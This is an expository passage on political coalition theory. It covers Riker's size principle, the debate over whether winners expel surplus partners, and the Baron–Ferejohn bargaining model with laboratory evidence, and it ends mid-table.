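# Minimum winning coalitions and the expulsion of surplus partners after victory

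## Winning coalitions, surplus partners and how spoils are divided

A coalition is a group of people, political parties, states or armies that act together to get something none of them could get alone. Coalitions form to pass laws, govern, win wars and seize power, and the winners then divide the gains, such as ministries, money, territory or control of the state. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker argued that winners have reason to include no more members than they need to win, because fewer members then share the gains. Political scientists call this the size principle. It implies that if a coalition has won and could have done so without one of its members, the others stand to gain by expelling that member.

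Whether winners expel surplus partners matters for legislatures and cabinets, alliances at the end of a war, juntas and rebel fronts, and groups of AI systems that might one day hold power together. Discussing it requires a few terms, mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Who can win without whom

A *winning coalition* is a group with enough votes or power to impose its decision on everyone else. Game theorists often model this with a weighted voting game, in which each player has a weight (such as its seats in parliament or, more loosely, its soldiers or wealth) and a coalition wins if its combined weight reaches a threshold called the quota. The players outside a winning coalition form a *losing coalition*. If neither side reaches the quota, each is a *blocking coalition*, able to stop the other from acting but unable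 to act itself.

Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A coalition wins if its combined power is more than 6, half the total. No player can win alone, but any two can, since even the two weakest have a combined power of 7. The strongest player is in no better position to win than the weakest, because each needs exactly one partner and either of the others will do.

If all three join forces, their coalition is *oversized*, meaning that it contains at least one *surplus partner*, a member without whom it would still win. Here each member is surplus individually, since the other two would still have a majority. But two cannot leave together, because the remaining member would lose. Calling a partner surplus therefore assumes that the others stay. Textbooks call a member *critical* in the opposite case, when its departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. The university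 course text *a look at power* has an example with five players in which only the two strongest are critical, and the coalition would keep its majority if any one of the other three left.

A *minimal winning coalition* is one in which every member is critical, so that it would stop winning if anyone left. All three pairs in the example qualify. A *minimum winning coalition* is the winning coalition with the smallest total weight, which in the example is the pair of players 3 and 4, with 7. Fishburn and Brams (1996), in *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games*, keep the two ideas apart by calling the lightest one "least winning". Riker and many writers since have used "minimum winning coalition" for any minimal one. This causes little confusion in Riker's own analysis, because he mostly gives every player the same weight and the two ideas differ only when weights are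 unequal. For example, any 51 members of a body of 101 equal voters are both a minimal and a minimum winning coalition.

If a fourth player with a power of 1 joins the example, the total rises to 13 and a coalition needs more than 6.5 to win. The three old pairs still win, and the newcomer cannot turn a losing coalition into a winning one, since even with the player whose power is 5 it reaches only 6. Malkevitch, in *Weighted Voting Games and Power Indices*, gives the standard name for such a player, a *dummy*, which has some weight but belongs to no minimal winning coalition and so is surplus in every winning coalition it joins.

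### What a coalition is worth

The *value* of a coalition is what its members can secure together, whatever the players outside it do. Riker built on the 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern calculated this value by assuming that everyone outside the coalition combines against it. This assumption reduces a game with many players to a contest between two sides. They applied it to *zero-sum games*, in which whatever some players gain the others lose, so the value of a coalition is the value of its opponents with the sign reversed, as Damiani (2026) explains in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, a study of Riker's book.

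If three players each put a third of a prize into a pot and the winning coalition takes the pot, a winning pair stakes two thirds and collects the whole. The pair gains one third, which is what the excluded player loses. If all three combine, they only get back what they put in. In a zero-sum game, a coalition of everyone has a value of zero because there is no loser to gain from.

Political spoils are usually easier to picture as a fixed prize that already exists, such as a set of cabinet posts, with the losers getting nothing. This changes only the starting point of the arithmetic, and the assumption behind the size principle still holds, since a coalition that is already winning gets no more by adding another member. Martin Shubik, the economist who anonymously refereed Riker's manuscript for Yale University Press, thought Riker relied too heavily on the zero-sum condition. He thought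 much of the analysis would hold wherever interests were sharply opposed, even if the total at stake could vary.

A *side payment* is a transfer from one player to another to secure support or to be allowed to stay in the coalition. It can be money, an office or a promise about future policy. Riker also counted threats of reprisal as side payments. Shubik objected, and his objection seems right, because a threat may change what someone does but transfers nothing, so it belongs with the moves of the game.

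### Dividing the spoils

Von Neumann and Morgenstern require only that each member of a coalition get at least what it could get alone and that the shares add up to the coalition's value. Players 3 and 4 can win nothing alone, so these conditions allow any split between them, including those that give everything to one player. Narrowing the range of splits requires another rule.

The most familiar rule divides the spoils in proportion to power. It is at least roughly realistic for cabinets, where parties tend to receive ministries in proportion to the seats they bring, a regularity political scientists call Gamson's law. In the example, the rule gives these shares.

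| Winning coalition | Combined power | Player 3 gets | Player 4 gets | Player 5 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 43% | 57% | nothing |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 37.5% | nothing | 62.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | nothing | 44% | 56% |

Suppose players 3, 4 and 5 have won together and divide the prize in proportion to their power. Players 3 and 4 receive 25% and 33%. If they drop player 5, they still win, and their shares rise to 43% and 57%. Each unit of power brings its holder the prize divided by the coalition's combined power, which is about 8% of the prize with all three players and about 14% with only players 3 and 4. Every member therefore wants the coalition to have as little combined power as possible, provided that it still wins and includes them. Player 5 would most like to pair with player 3, but players 3 and 4 both do better with each other than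 with player 5, so the strongest of the three is left out.

Player 5 can challenge that result by offering player 3 a side payment. Under the proportional rule, player 3 would get 37.5% in a pair with player 5, against 43% with player 4. A transfer of 6 points closes the gap and leaves player 5 with 56.5%, compared with 42% in the full coalition and nothing if excluded. Player 4 can then make a counter-offer. But player 5 cannot buy a place in the full coalition, because the other two would need 43% and 57%, the whole prize, to do as well as they would without player 5.

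Which partner is most at risk of expulsion depends on how the spoils are divided. Riker adopted the conclusion, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment of the three-person game, that the two partners in a winning pair split equally. Under that rule each player gets a third in the full coalition and half in any pair, so two players still gain by dropping the third, but the rule doesn't determine which player is dropped. With proportional shares, removing the heaviest partner frees the most. Fishburn and Brams examined whether size is a handicap more generally. Their earlier work had found that lighter players tend to have less bargaining power when any minimal winning coalition may form, but more when only the lightest ones do. When they worked through every set of such coalitions for up to six players, with better measures of power, they found the second effect weaker than they had thought.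 A player's size made little difference to its chance of belonging to a least winning coalition. Player 5's disadvantage is therefore partly a result of the particular numbers.

By removing player 5, players 3 and 4 gain the 42% of the prize that player 5 held, so they lose if the expulsion itself destroys more than that, for instance through a civil war. If the spoils grow when all three cooperate, the total has to be at least 71% larger with player 5 than without before players 3 and 4 are content to keep all three on proportional terms. Both thresholds are high because player 5 takes such a large share. A partner with a claim to 3% of the spoils would be safe if expelling it destroyed even 4% of them.

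### Forming small and shedding later

The size principle combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that players forming a coalition choose no more partners than they need, and the second is that a coalition that wins with surplus partners expels them. Damiani recounts how Riker used the second claim to test the first, looking in American history for leaders who had more support than they needed and asking whether they tried to reduce it. But either claim could be true without the other. Parties might bargain to form cabinets with no surplus partners and yet never expel a partner that had joined. Rebels might accept every ally they could find while the outcome was in doubt, then start purging them on the day they reached the capital.

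Leaving a party out of a coalition before it forms only requires not making it an offer. *Expulsion*, the removal of a member by the other members, takes away something the expelled member already holds, and that member may have ministries or regiments with which to resist. Expulsion also differs from a member's own decision to leave, but the two are easy to confuse in a dataset that records only that a coalition got smaller.

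Many formal models cannot represent expulsion. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on binding agreements (promises that can be enforced), separates the question of whether an all-inclusive coalition forms from the question of whether it survives. But in its model, the members of a coalition act as a single player once they have signed, and they never revisit the division they agreed on. Such a coalition has, in the paper's words, "no internal politics". According to the paper, letting members renegotiate would probably change its results on formation materially.

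Renegotiation matters because victory can turn a necessary partner into a surplus one. Beating an opponent often takes more force than keeping him down. If players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are at war with an enemy whose power is 10, the total is 22 and winning takes more than 11. The strongest pair has only 9, so the three need one another, and their alliance, with 12, is minimal winning. Victory reduces the enemy's power to 1 and the total to 13. The allies are now in the same position as the three players in the earlier example, with the enemy as a dummy. Any two can hold what they have won even if the third joins the enemy. Any one ally is therefore surplus because the enemy shrank, although none of the allies has grown weaker or let the others down.

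The enemy's remaining power affects which allies can be expelled. If it keeps a power of 2, the total is 14 and winning takes more than 7. Players 3 and 4 have exactly 7 between them, so they cannot win on their own and the alliance needs player 5. Player 5 can win with either of them, so either one is still surplus. If the enemy kept a power of only 1, the total would be 13, and players 3 and 4 could win without player 5.

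The law can also set a higher threshold for some votes than for governing. In June 2012 the Greek parties ND and PASOK had enough seats to govern together, but they formed a government with a third party, DIMAR. Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, describe what followed. DIMAR soon left of its own accord. The other two still had enough seats to govern, which took 151 of 300, but they needed 180 votes to elect a president in December 2014. They fell short, parliament was dissolved, and they lost power after the election that followed. They had not needed DIMAR's deputies to govern, but they lacked those votes when the higher quota applied.

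The force needed to stay in power does not always fall after a victory. Smith (2023) uses "winning coalition" for the supporters a ruler needs to stay in office. His theory, developed with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, predicts that rulers widen this group when they mainly fear a popular revolt and narrow it when they mainly fear a coup. By this theory, a new regime facing popular unrest would have reason to take in partners.

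Rulers may also expel partners because they fear a coup. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews argue, with supporting evidence, that dictators who take power in a regime-changing coup benefit from purging the people who helped them, because those people have shown that they are willing to overthrow a ruler. Such partners may be a threat whether they are surplus or badly needed. A purge after a victory therefore does not by itself confirm Riker's reasoning, which concerns partners who take too large a share of the spoils for what they add.

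## Riker's argument that winners expel partners they do not need

Riker stated the size principle in two forms. The first is a theorem that only minimum winning coalitions form in games where players are rational and fully informed, one side's gains equal the other's losses, and players can make side payments. The second is a claim about politics that he meant to be tested. In situations that resemble such games, he wrote, participants create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". Because this version depends on beliefs, it is consistent with leaders wanting extra members when they are unsure of some supporters.

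Political scientists argued for much of the 1970s about whether the theorem is true. Riker had treated side payments as a way for leaders to recruit members. His critics pointed out that a member facing expulsion can also pay the others to let it stay.

### How a coalition's value changes with its size

In a zero-sum game the winners gain only what the losers lose, so a larger coalition has fewer players to take from. For example, suppose five equal players decide by majority, and a player who faces the other four alone loses 20. Three players together can gain at most 40, because the other two can always act separately and limit their losses to 20 each. Four players together gain 20, and all five together gain nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the maximum gain for any number of players, which is the number of losers multiplied by what one isolated player loses.

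Three winners may get less than 40 if the two losers can limit their losses by working together. How much less depends on the game, so Riker sorted games by how a winning coalition's value changes when it grows beyond the size it needs to win, as Damiani recounts in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*.

The value of a winning coalition may fall with each added member. Suppose a coalition of three is worth 30, one of four is worth 20 and one of five is worth 0. If members share equally, each gets 10, 5 or 0 respectively. Members of the larger coalitions can do better by dropping someone. Riker called a coalition "unrealizable" if rational members would reject it for an alternative immediately open to them, so only the coalition of three is realizable here.

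The value may also stay the same, as when the spoils are a fixed set of offices. If a coalition wins 20 with either three or four players, each player gets 6.7 in the smaller coalition and 5 in the larger, so Riker's conclusion still holds.

Riker's theory has more difficulty when a coalition's value rises with size before it falls. If three players win 10 and four win 20, members get 3.3 each in the smaller coalition and 5 each in the larger, so the three have reason to welcome a fourth. Riker's reasoning then rules out only coalitions larger than the one with the highest value. His 1973 textbook with Peter Ordeshook offered a further argument for games with rising values, but in *The Minimum Winning Coalition*, Riker (1977) acknowledged that the textbook had called this argument "organizational" rather than mathematical. A rising total does not always protect the extra member, however,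 because members care about their own shares. If three players win 18 and four win 20, each member's share falls from 6 to 5 when the fourth joins.

Riker's argument required only that some participants choose the larger payoff and that political institutions reward them with success, not that every politician makes such calculations. He also did not think that leaders understood their own behaviour in terms of coalition size. He imagined a leader with an overwhelming majority who finds that the party contains too many conflicting interests to satisfy any of them. The leader decides to satisfy one, and "if others are offended, they may leave the coalition". A leader can thus expel partners without any formal act.

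### Why uncertain players build larger coalitions

Riker later relaxed the assumption of full information in an example with 101 players. Two blocs have 48 loyal members each, and five players belong to neither. A bloc needs 51 members to win, so it must recruit three of the five. Each bloc makes offers from a fund, and one fund is larger than the other. Neither bloc can see what the unattached players are doing. A recruit collects the promised sum only if the bloc it joins wins.

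Riker argued that a bloc in this position should make offers to four or five players. If, for example, each unattached player accepts with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, a bloc that approaches exactly three has a 51% chance of getting all three. Approaching four raises its chance of getting at least three to 82%, and approaching five raises it to 94%. The extra offers also produce surplus partners. A bloc that approaches four players and wins will have 52 members half the time, when it needed only 51.

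Riker generalized this example into the *information effect*, the hypothesis that the less coalition-builders know, the larger the coalitions they try to form and the more often the winning coalition exceeds the minimum size. Damiani finds the example incomplete, because a bloc could also spend its whole fund on better offers to just three players, and Riker did not show why that would be worse. Which strategy is better presumably depends on how much a bigger offer improves the odds of acceptance, which Riker's example does not specify. The hypothesis is plausible, and it suggests how a coalition might acquire partners it later wants to lose. Leaders take on extra members as insurance while the result is in doubt, and winning removes much of that doubt.

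But the information effect makes the claim about politics hard to refute. Whenever a coalition turns out larger than it needed to be, a defender of the size principle can answer that its leaders were unsure of their numbers. A coalition of the minimum size is also weak evidence, since it might have formed for other reasons. Riker examined laboratory experiments on small groups and decided they were unlikely to settle the question, so he relied on history, where he could find leaders whose coalition already included almost everyone and who therefore could not have been in doubt. Besides the American cases, he pointed to the collapse of wartime alliances after victory.

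### Butterworth's objection and Riker's reply

The political scientist Robert Butterworth was the first to attack the theorem, in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1971). He used the game in which three winners share 30, four share 20 and five share 0. Because the game is zero-sum, two losers who act together lose 30 between them and a lone loser loses 20. Butterworth's successors also used this example, and Damiani follows the dispute through it in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, a later chapter of the same 2026 book.

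Suppose A, B, C and D have formed a coalition and get 5 each. A, B and C could expel D and get 10 each. D would then join E on the losing side and, if the two split the loss equally, fall from 5 to −15. To avoid expulsion, D pays 6 to each of the other three, 18 in total, which leaves it with −13 instead of −15. A, B and C now have 11 each, more than the 10 they would get without D. All four prefer this arrangement to D's expulsion, so the coalition keeps four members.

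| Outcome | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four win and share equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| A, B and C expel D | 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 |
| D pays 6 to each of the others and stays | 11 | 11 | 11 | −13 | −20 |

D can pay enough to stay in, even though the game is zero-sum and D is the weaker party, because expelling D would also benefit E. If the other three expel D, they gain 15 in total and D loses 20. The remaining 5 goes to E, whose loss shrinks from 20 to 15 once D is also outside the coalition. If they keep D, the four partners deny E that 5 and can divide it among themselves. D's payment of 18 gives the other three 3 more than the 15 they would have gained by expelling D.

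Butterworth kept part of Riker's account. He proposed replacing the size principle with a *maximum number of positive gainers* principle, which limits how many players can come out ahead but allows the winning coalition to have other members. In the example, only A, B and C come out ahead, as Riker would expect, but D also belongs to the winning coalition. Butterworth's principle covers the cases that Riker's covers, as well as those in which some members of the winning coalition end up worse off than they started.

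Riker (1971) replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, in *Comment on Butterworth, "A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions"*. He argued that if A, B and C end up with 33 between them, Butterworth has in effect supposed that a coalition of three is worth 33, although the rules of the game give three players 30.

The reply is weak as a point about addition, because the coalition has four members and 33 less 13 is 20, exactly what four players win. But it raises a real difficulty with the bribe. D and E lose 13 and 20, or 33 together, while as a pair they could limit their joint loss to 30. If D lost 12 and E lost 18, both would be better off than under the bribe. The three winners keep 33 only as long as D and E don't make that deal.

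### Shepsle's demand for a stated solution concept

Kenneth Shepsle, who had trained at Riker's university, Rochester, pointed out in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974) that Riker and Butterworth had both argued about which coalitions would last without basing their arguments on a *solution concept*, a precise rule for deciding which outcomes of a game are stable. Game theorists use such a rule before they draw conclusions about what players will do.

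Shepsle began with the solution that von Neumann and Morgenstern had used, the *stable set*. It is a collection of divisions in which no division defeats another, and every division outside it loses to at least one inside. One division defeats another if some group prefers it and has the power to bring it about. For Butterworth's game, Shepsle gave a stable set in which three winners get 10 each and two losers share a loss of 30 in any proportion, as long as neither loses more than 20. The bribe that leaves D with −13 and E with −20 is not in this set, because D and E together lose 33 instead of 30.

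The stable set specifies what each player gets but not who belongs to which coalition, and some of its divisions are compatible with more than one size of coalition. Shepsle therefore required every coalition that forms to receive at least its value. A coalition of four that includes D must then get at least 20, so D can lose no more than 10 while A, B and C have 10 each. E, on its own, can lose no more than 20. Since D and E must lose 30 between them, D must lose exactly 10 and E exactly 20. Butterworth's larger coalition is therefore possible only at this one extreme point, where D pays 5 to each of its three partners and leaves them exactly as well off as if they had expelled it.

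To decide whether players would settle at that point, Shepsle borrowed an idea from the *bargaining set*, which the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had devised to describe haggling among partners. A player can object to another by proposing a coalition that leaves the other out. The proposal must give the objector more than it has now and the other members at least as much as they have now. The target can counter with a coalition that excludes the objector and gives all its members at least what they have now. It must also match the objector's offer to anyone included in both coalitions. An outcome is stable if every objection can be countered in this way.

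Shepsle concluded that the coalition of four fails this test, and that the only outcomes that pass are those in which three winners share the gain equally and two losers share the loss equally. *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), his rejoinder to further comments by Butterworth, also considers what E might do while D is giving up points to keep its place. E is losing 20 and could propose a new winning coalition with two of the current winners, in which an equal share would be 10. E therefore has 30 points to bargain with, and could offer the two almost 25 each and still end up slightly better off. D's place is not secure while E can bid for the same partners.

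E's offer would also work against a minimal winning coalition. When A, B and C hold 10 each, D and E can each tempt two of the three winners away. Shepsle accepted this, writing that forces in the game push coalitions toward the minimum size but "fail to keep them at that point". He still expected minimum winning coalitions in all but extreme cases, given further assumptions about what members intend and can do. Shepsle's work only partly supported Riker, since he had found a reason for expulsion but none for the remaining partners to stay together.

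### The proof through the bargaining set

Richard McKelvey, who had recently finished his doctorate with Riker, and Richard D. Smith provided the formal proof a year later. In an unpublished 1975 comment, they identified two technical mistakes in Shepsle's analysis. He had treated the bargaining set as part of the stable set, which is correct only under certain conditions, and he had allowed players to raise objections against members of other coalitions, although the theory concerns objections between partners in the same coalition. But they thought that he was on the right track and that a simpler argument would be enough.

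Their argument uses a condition from Aumann and Maschler's original theory, *coalitional rationality*, which requires every group within an existing coalition to receive at least what it could win by itself. In Butterworth's game any three players can win 30, so any three members of a coalition of four must together receive at least 30. But the coalition has only 20 to divide, and the three members with the smallest shares can have at most three quarters of it, or 15. No division satisfies the condition, so no coalition of four is stable.

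The same reasoning shows why the bribe fails. After D has paid, A, B and C have no reason to expel it, since together they hold 33 and would win only 30 without it. But A, B and D together hold only 9 (11, 11 and −13), and they could also win 30. They could expel C and take, for instance, 14, 14 and 2, which all three would prefer. D's payment keeps its three recipients from jointly expelling it, but does not stop two of them from joining D to expel the third.

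McKelvey and Smith proved two general theorems from this condition. One covers *simple games*, in which a coalition wins either a given prize or nothing. Under coalitional rationality, a winning coalition is either minimal or contains some members who would do just as well outside it. If the others could win without a surplus partner, they must already be getting the whole prize, which leaves nothing for that partner. Such a partner may therefore belong to the coalition as long as it receives no share.

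The other theorem covers games in which all players are interchangeable and the value per member falls when a minimal winning coalition adds members. In these games, every stable winning coalition is minimal, even if the total value rises with size. For example, if three players win 18 and four win 20, the three worst-paid of the four get at most 15 between them and could get 18 without the fourth.

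Riker accepted this approach, citing the bargaining set in his 1977 article and thanking Smith for pointing out its relevance. But Damiani thinks the proof turned a claim about politics into a purely mathematical result, and suggests that this, together with the proof's simplicity, may be why McKelvey and Smith never published it. The proof assumes that every group inside a coalition already gets what it could win alone. This comes close to restating the conclusion, because it rules out any coalition in which some members would gain by expelling the rest. Shepsle had seen this when McKelvey told him of the result, and in his rejoinder he called the size principle an "immediate consequence" of the stronger condition.

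Without the condition, the rest of the bargaining set theory does not rule out the larger coalition. Suppose A, B, C and D share 20 equally, and A objects to D by proposing that A, B and C leave and take 10 each. D can answer by offering to join B and C on the same terms, leaving A out. Since the players are interchangeable and have equal shares, any player can answer an objection by taking the objector's place. The coalition of four therefore passes the test, although any three of its members could double their gains by leaving out the fourth. Later versions of the theory dropped the condition. In *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games*, the mathematicians Davis and Maschler required each individual to get at least what it could get alone, but set no similar requirement for groups.

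How much the theory predicts thus depends on which moves it allows. Lazarova, Borm and colleagues (2006) later built a bargaining set that separates deals among existing partners from deals with outsiders. In every weighted voting game where the weights can be chosen so that all minimal winning coalitions have the same total, at least one stable outcome has a minimal winning coalition facing everyone else. Riker made the stronger claim that no other kind of winning coalition occurs.

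### When losers gain nothing by combining

In *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, Frohlich (1975) asked in which games a partner threatened with expulsion could not keep its place by offering concessions. He found that Riker's conclusion holds only where the players outside a minimum winning coalition have no incentive to form coalitions among themselves. In every other game of the kind Riker considered, larger winning coalitions are possible.

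The more the losers can help one another, the more a threatened partner can offer the winners to stay in the coalition, as the five-player example shows. If the rules are changed so that three players win 40, the most they can win given what isolated players lose, D and E lose 20 each whether or not they cooperate. If A, B and C then expel D from a coalition of four, they gain 25, D loses 25 and E is unaffected. D would have to give them the full 25 just to match that gain, and would be no better off than outside the coalition. In Butterworth's version, D and E save 10 by combining, and that saving makes a bribe worthwhile.

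Frohlich also allowed for competition among those who expect to lose, so he considered only games with at least five players, where a minimum winning coalition leaves at least two outside. In Butterworth's game, D and E lose 15 each if neither pays for a place. If D alone pays, it loses 13 and E loses 20, so E has good reason to make its own offer. If they bid against each other, they could push the winners' total from 33 toward 40, where the successful bidder also loses 20. Both would do better to agree not to pay, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

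Frohlich's result and McKelvey and Smith's theorem are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Frohlich compared what a winning group gets with and without payments from the players it might exclude. McKelvey and Smith also counted every other group that could form inside the larger coalition, including two winners and the partner who paid. Which comparison suits a real coalition depends on how easily its members can regroup. D's offer may well keep it in if A, B and C are old allies who would never turn on one another, but not if any three players will combine as readily as any other three.

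Russell Hardin, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, reached a conclusion close to Frohlich's in *Hollow Victory* (1976). In his example, a coalition of four divides its gains as 26, 26, 26 and −28. The fourth member is surplus, and three players win more in total than four do. Yet the other three would lose by evicting the fourth, because its payments to them are worth more than the increase in the coalition's value. For games with interchangeable players, Hardin stated that Riker's argument guarantees minimum winning coalitions exactly when every losing coalition leaves each of its members with only what that member could secure alone. He called such games *supersymmetric* and considered them very rare.

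Hardin also doubted that the theorem described actual voting. In the US House of Representatives, roll-call votes overwhelmingly violated the size principle, and more than a fifth of them were nearly unanimous. These votes do not refute the theorem, which concerns supersymmetric zero-sum games. Hardin inferred from them that the House does not generally play such games.

Hardin was equally sceptical about the US Supreme Court, to which the political scientist David Rohde had applied the principle. All nine justices may agree on who should win a case, but a majority opinion needs only five votes, so its author might be expected to compromise with only enough justices to reach five. Hardin found that Rohde's raw figures did not support this idea. The expected pattern appeared only after Rohde sorted the cases by whether they involved a threat to the Court, a classification Hardin considered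 subjective. In cases without a threat, five-member majorities were more common than expected by chance, but so were majorities of eight and nine. In cases with a threat, unanimous and overwhelming majorities were unusually common.

A further problem with large bodies is that each possible coalition needs its own value if members are not interchangeable, and a body of 100 members has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible coalitions. Riker and Ordeshook had suggested that the size principle would be especially useful for games with very many players, because other solutions become unmanageable. Hardin thought that neither Riker's principle nor Butterworth's applied to large bodies.

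### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem that McKelvey and Smith proved is sound, but how well it applies to a real coalition depends on how nearly that coalition meets its assumptions. The most familiar assumption is that the prize is fixed, or at least does not grow in proportion to the number of winners. If A, B and C can win 30 and adding D raises the prize to at least 40, D is safe, because the other three would not gain on average by leaving D out.

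The argument also requires spoils that members can divide finely and transfer to one another. Expelling D benefits A, B and C because they can share what D was receiving. If the coalition's reward is a law that all four members wanted, expelling D does not give the others more of it. In 1983 the political scientist David Koehler reworked the theory using only the order in which players rank outcomes, without amounts they can add or transfer. He identified circumstances in which members have no incentive to reduce an oversized coalition, but none in which they have an incentive to enlarge a winning one. McKelvey and Ordeshook, with Mark Winer, developed a theory in which possible coalitions compete for members through the proposals they offer, and tested it in experiments. By then they had abandoned the single number for each coalition's value on which Riker's argument rested.

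The dispute began because a threatened partner can also use transfers, paying the others to let it stay. But the payment is worthwhile only if the recipients keep their promise. In Butterworth's example, D gives up 18 in return for such a promise, and A, B and C would like to keep the money and expel D anyway. The theories in this dispute assume that agreements hold, whereas in models such as that of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the winners of one fight can go on to eliminate some of their own members.

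Finally, expelling a member costs a group nothing in these games. A group that could win 30 by itself does so, and the member it drops cannot damage the prize. Shepsle mentioned a way to relax this assumption. If forming a new coalition and negotiating its terms has a cost, a division may last even though some groups get less than they could win, as long as the shortfall is smaller than the cost. When A, B, C and D share 20 equally, any three of them hold 15 and could win 30. The equal coalition of four would therefore be safe from its own members only if breaking with the fourth cost the other three at least 15, half of what they could win.

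## How legislatures buy majorities, and when a larger one costs less

Riker and his critics worked out what each group of players could win, then argued about which groups would last. They did not specify who makes the first offer or when bargaining ends, so a player could always try to upset an agreement with a better offer. Legislatures have rules about both, and Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) models such rules. In the model, a bare majority wins even though members cannot make binding agreements. Earlier work on local spending projects and later work on vote buying gave reasons why legislators might want more votes than a bill needs.

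### The price of a vote

The model has an odd number of members, n, who divide a fixed prize, such as a budget that each would like to spend in their own district. A lottery gives every member the same chance of becoming the proposer. The proposer names a share for each member, and everyone votes. Under a *closed rule*, nobody can amend the proposal. If a majority votes yes, the members collect their shares and the game ends. If the proposal fails, the lottery picks a proposer again. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much members value a share received one round later. With d at 0.8, a dollar received one round from now is worth 80 cents today, and with d at 1 it is worth the full dollar.

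Baron and Ferejohn focused on *stationary* strategies, in which members act the same way in every round, whatever happened earlier. All members are therefore in the same position just before each lottery. If they expect to agree at once and divide the whole prize, each can expect an average share of 1/n. Voting a proposal down returns everyone to that position one round later, which is worth d/n today. A member will therefore vote for any offer of at least d/n.

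The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own. The cheapest way to get them is to pick that many members at random, offer each d/n, and offer the rest nothing. This leaves the proposer with 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n), and the proposal passes in the first round.

With three members and d at 1, a vote costs one third of the prize. The proposer pays one partner 1/3, keeps 2/3 and gives the third member nothing. Each member is equally likely to have any of these roles, so each expects a third of the prize, as the calculation assumed. Paying the third member as well would halve the proposer's share to buy a vote the proposer doesn't need. In a chamber of 101, each of the 50 partners gets about 1% and the proposer keeps just over half. The right to propose is worth far more than a place in the majority, whereas Riker had expected two partners in a winning pair to split equally.

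The excluded member could try to break up the majority by promising the partner half of the prize for a no vote. But the partner has no reason to believe this, because if the excluded member became the next proposer, they could win any vote by offering a third, and nothing would bind them to give more. The model thus rules out the counter-offers that Shepsle thought could tempt members away from any winning coalition. It does so partly by ending the game at the first successful vote, so nobody has to decide whether to keep a partner afterwards. The model supports the claim that winners recruit no more partners than they need, but it doesn't show whether they would expel one.

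Members who expect more from waiting demand a larger share for their votes, which can make a strong member an unattractive partner. Suppose A, B and C have two rounds to divide a prize by majority vote, delay doesn't shrink the prize, and everyone gets nothing if the second proposal fails. The second proposer can take everything, so in the first round each member will accept a share equal to their chance of proposing in the second. If A has a 36% chance of proposing in each round and B and C have 32% each, B and C always choose each other as partners because A demands more, and A gets a share only when A proposes. A can therefore expect about 24% of the prize, while B and C can expect about 38% each.

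The prediction of a bare majority also depends heavily on members using stationary strategies. According to *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), a set of class notes on the model, if members can respond to what others did earlier, any division of the prize can be an equilibrium when the number of members, n, is at least five and d is between (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)) and 1. The lower limit is 0.875 for five members and approaches one half in large chambers.

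Suppose five members with a discount factor d of 0.9 expect to share 100 equally, but a proposer tries to keep 38 and give two partners 31 each. The two excluded members will vote no, so one more no vote defeats the proposal. Suppose also that everyone expects the next proposer to give 40 to one of the two partners, 30 to each excluded member and nothing to the member who proposed the unequal split. That partner does better to vote no, because 40 in the next round is worth 36 now. The threat works as long as any member who fails to carry it out can expect to be punished in the same way. An equal division among all five can then survive, although three members could outvote the other two.

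Even with stationary strategies, a proposer may want extra partners if other members can amend the bill. Under Baron and Ferejohn's *open rule*, a lottery picks one of the other members, who can either call a vote or make a rival proposal. A member with a share in the first proposal calls the vote, and one without a share makes a rival proposal. In a five-member legislature, a proposer who pays two partners faces an even chance that the lottery picks an excluded member. Paying three partners reduces the chance to one in four, and paying all four removes it. The proposer weighs this lower risk against the cost of the extra shares, so the winning coalition can be larger than a bare majority. Extra partners are most attractive when delay greatly reduces the value of the benefits.

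### Bare majorities in the laboratory

Economists and political scientists have tested the closed-rule model many times by having volunteers divide real money. Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, pooled data from 12 studies published up to 2018 in which the model gives all players equal prospects. Groups of three, five or seven people divided sums worth roughly 1 to 15 dollars per person, and everyone played at least ten games. Baranski and Morton counted a player as included if the proposal gave them at least 5% of the money.

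Proposers included exactly a bare majority in 62.1% of proposals. Offers that included every member were also frequent, and groups rarely rejected them. About 85% of first-round proposals passed, whereas under the model all of them should pass. Bare majorities became more common as players gained experience, and players with more votes proposed them more often. In groups of three, players with more than a third of the votes proposed bare majorities 82% of the time, compared with 71% for those with less than a third, although any two players had a majority and the extra votes gave nobody more power.

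Proposers kept much less than the model predicts. The table shows averages from first-round proposals in the sixth to tenth games, once players had some experience. It also shows what proposers would keep if they split the money equally within a bare majority.

| Players | d | Messages allowed | Predicted share | Equal split within a bare majority | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | no | 67% | 50% | 52% |
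| 3 | 0.5 | no | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | no | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.8 | no | 68% | 33% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.5 | no | 79% | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 67% | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.8 | yes | 68% | 33% | 56% |

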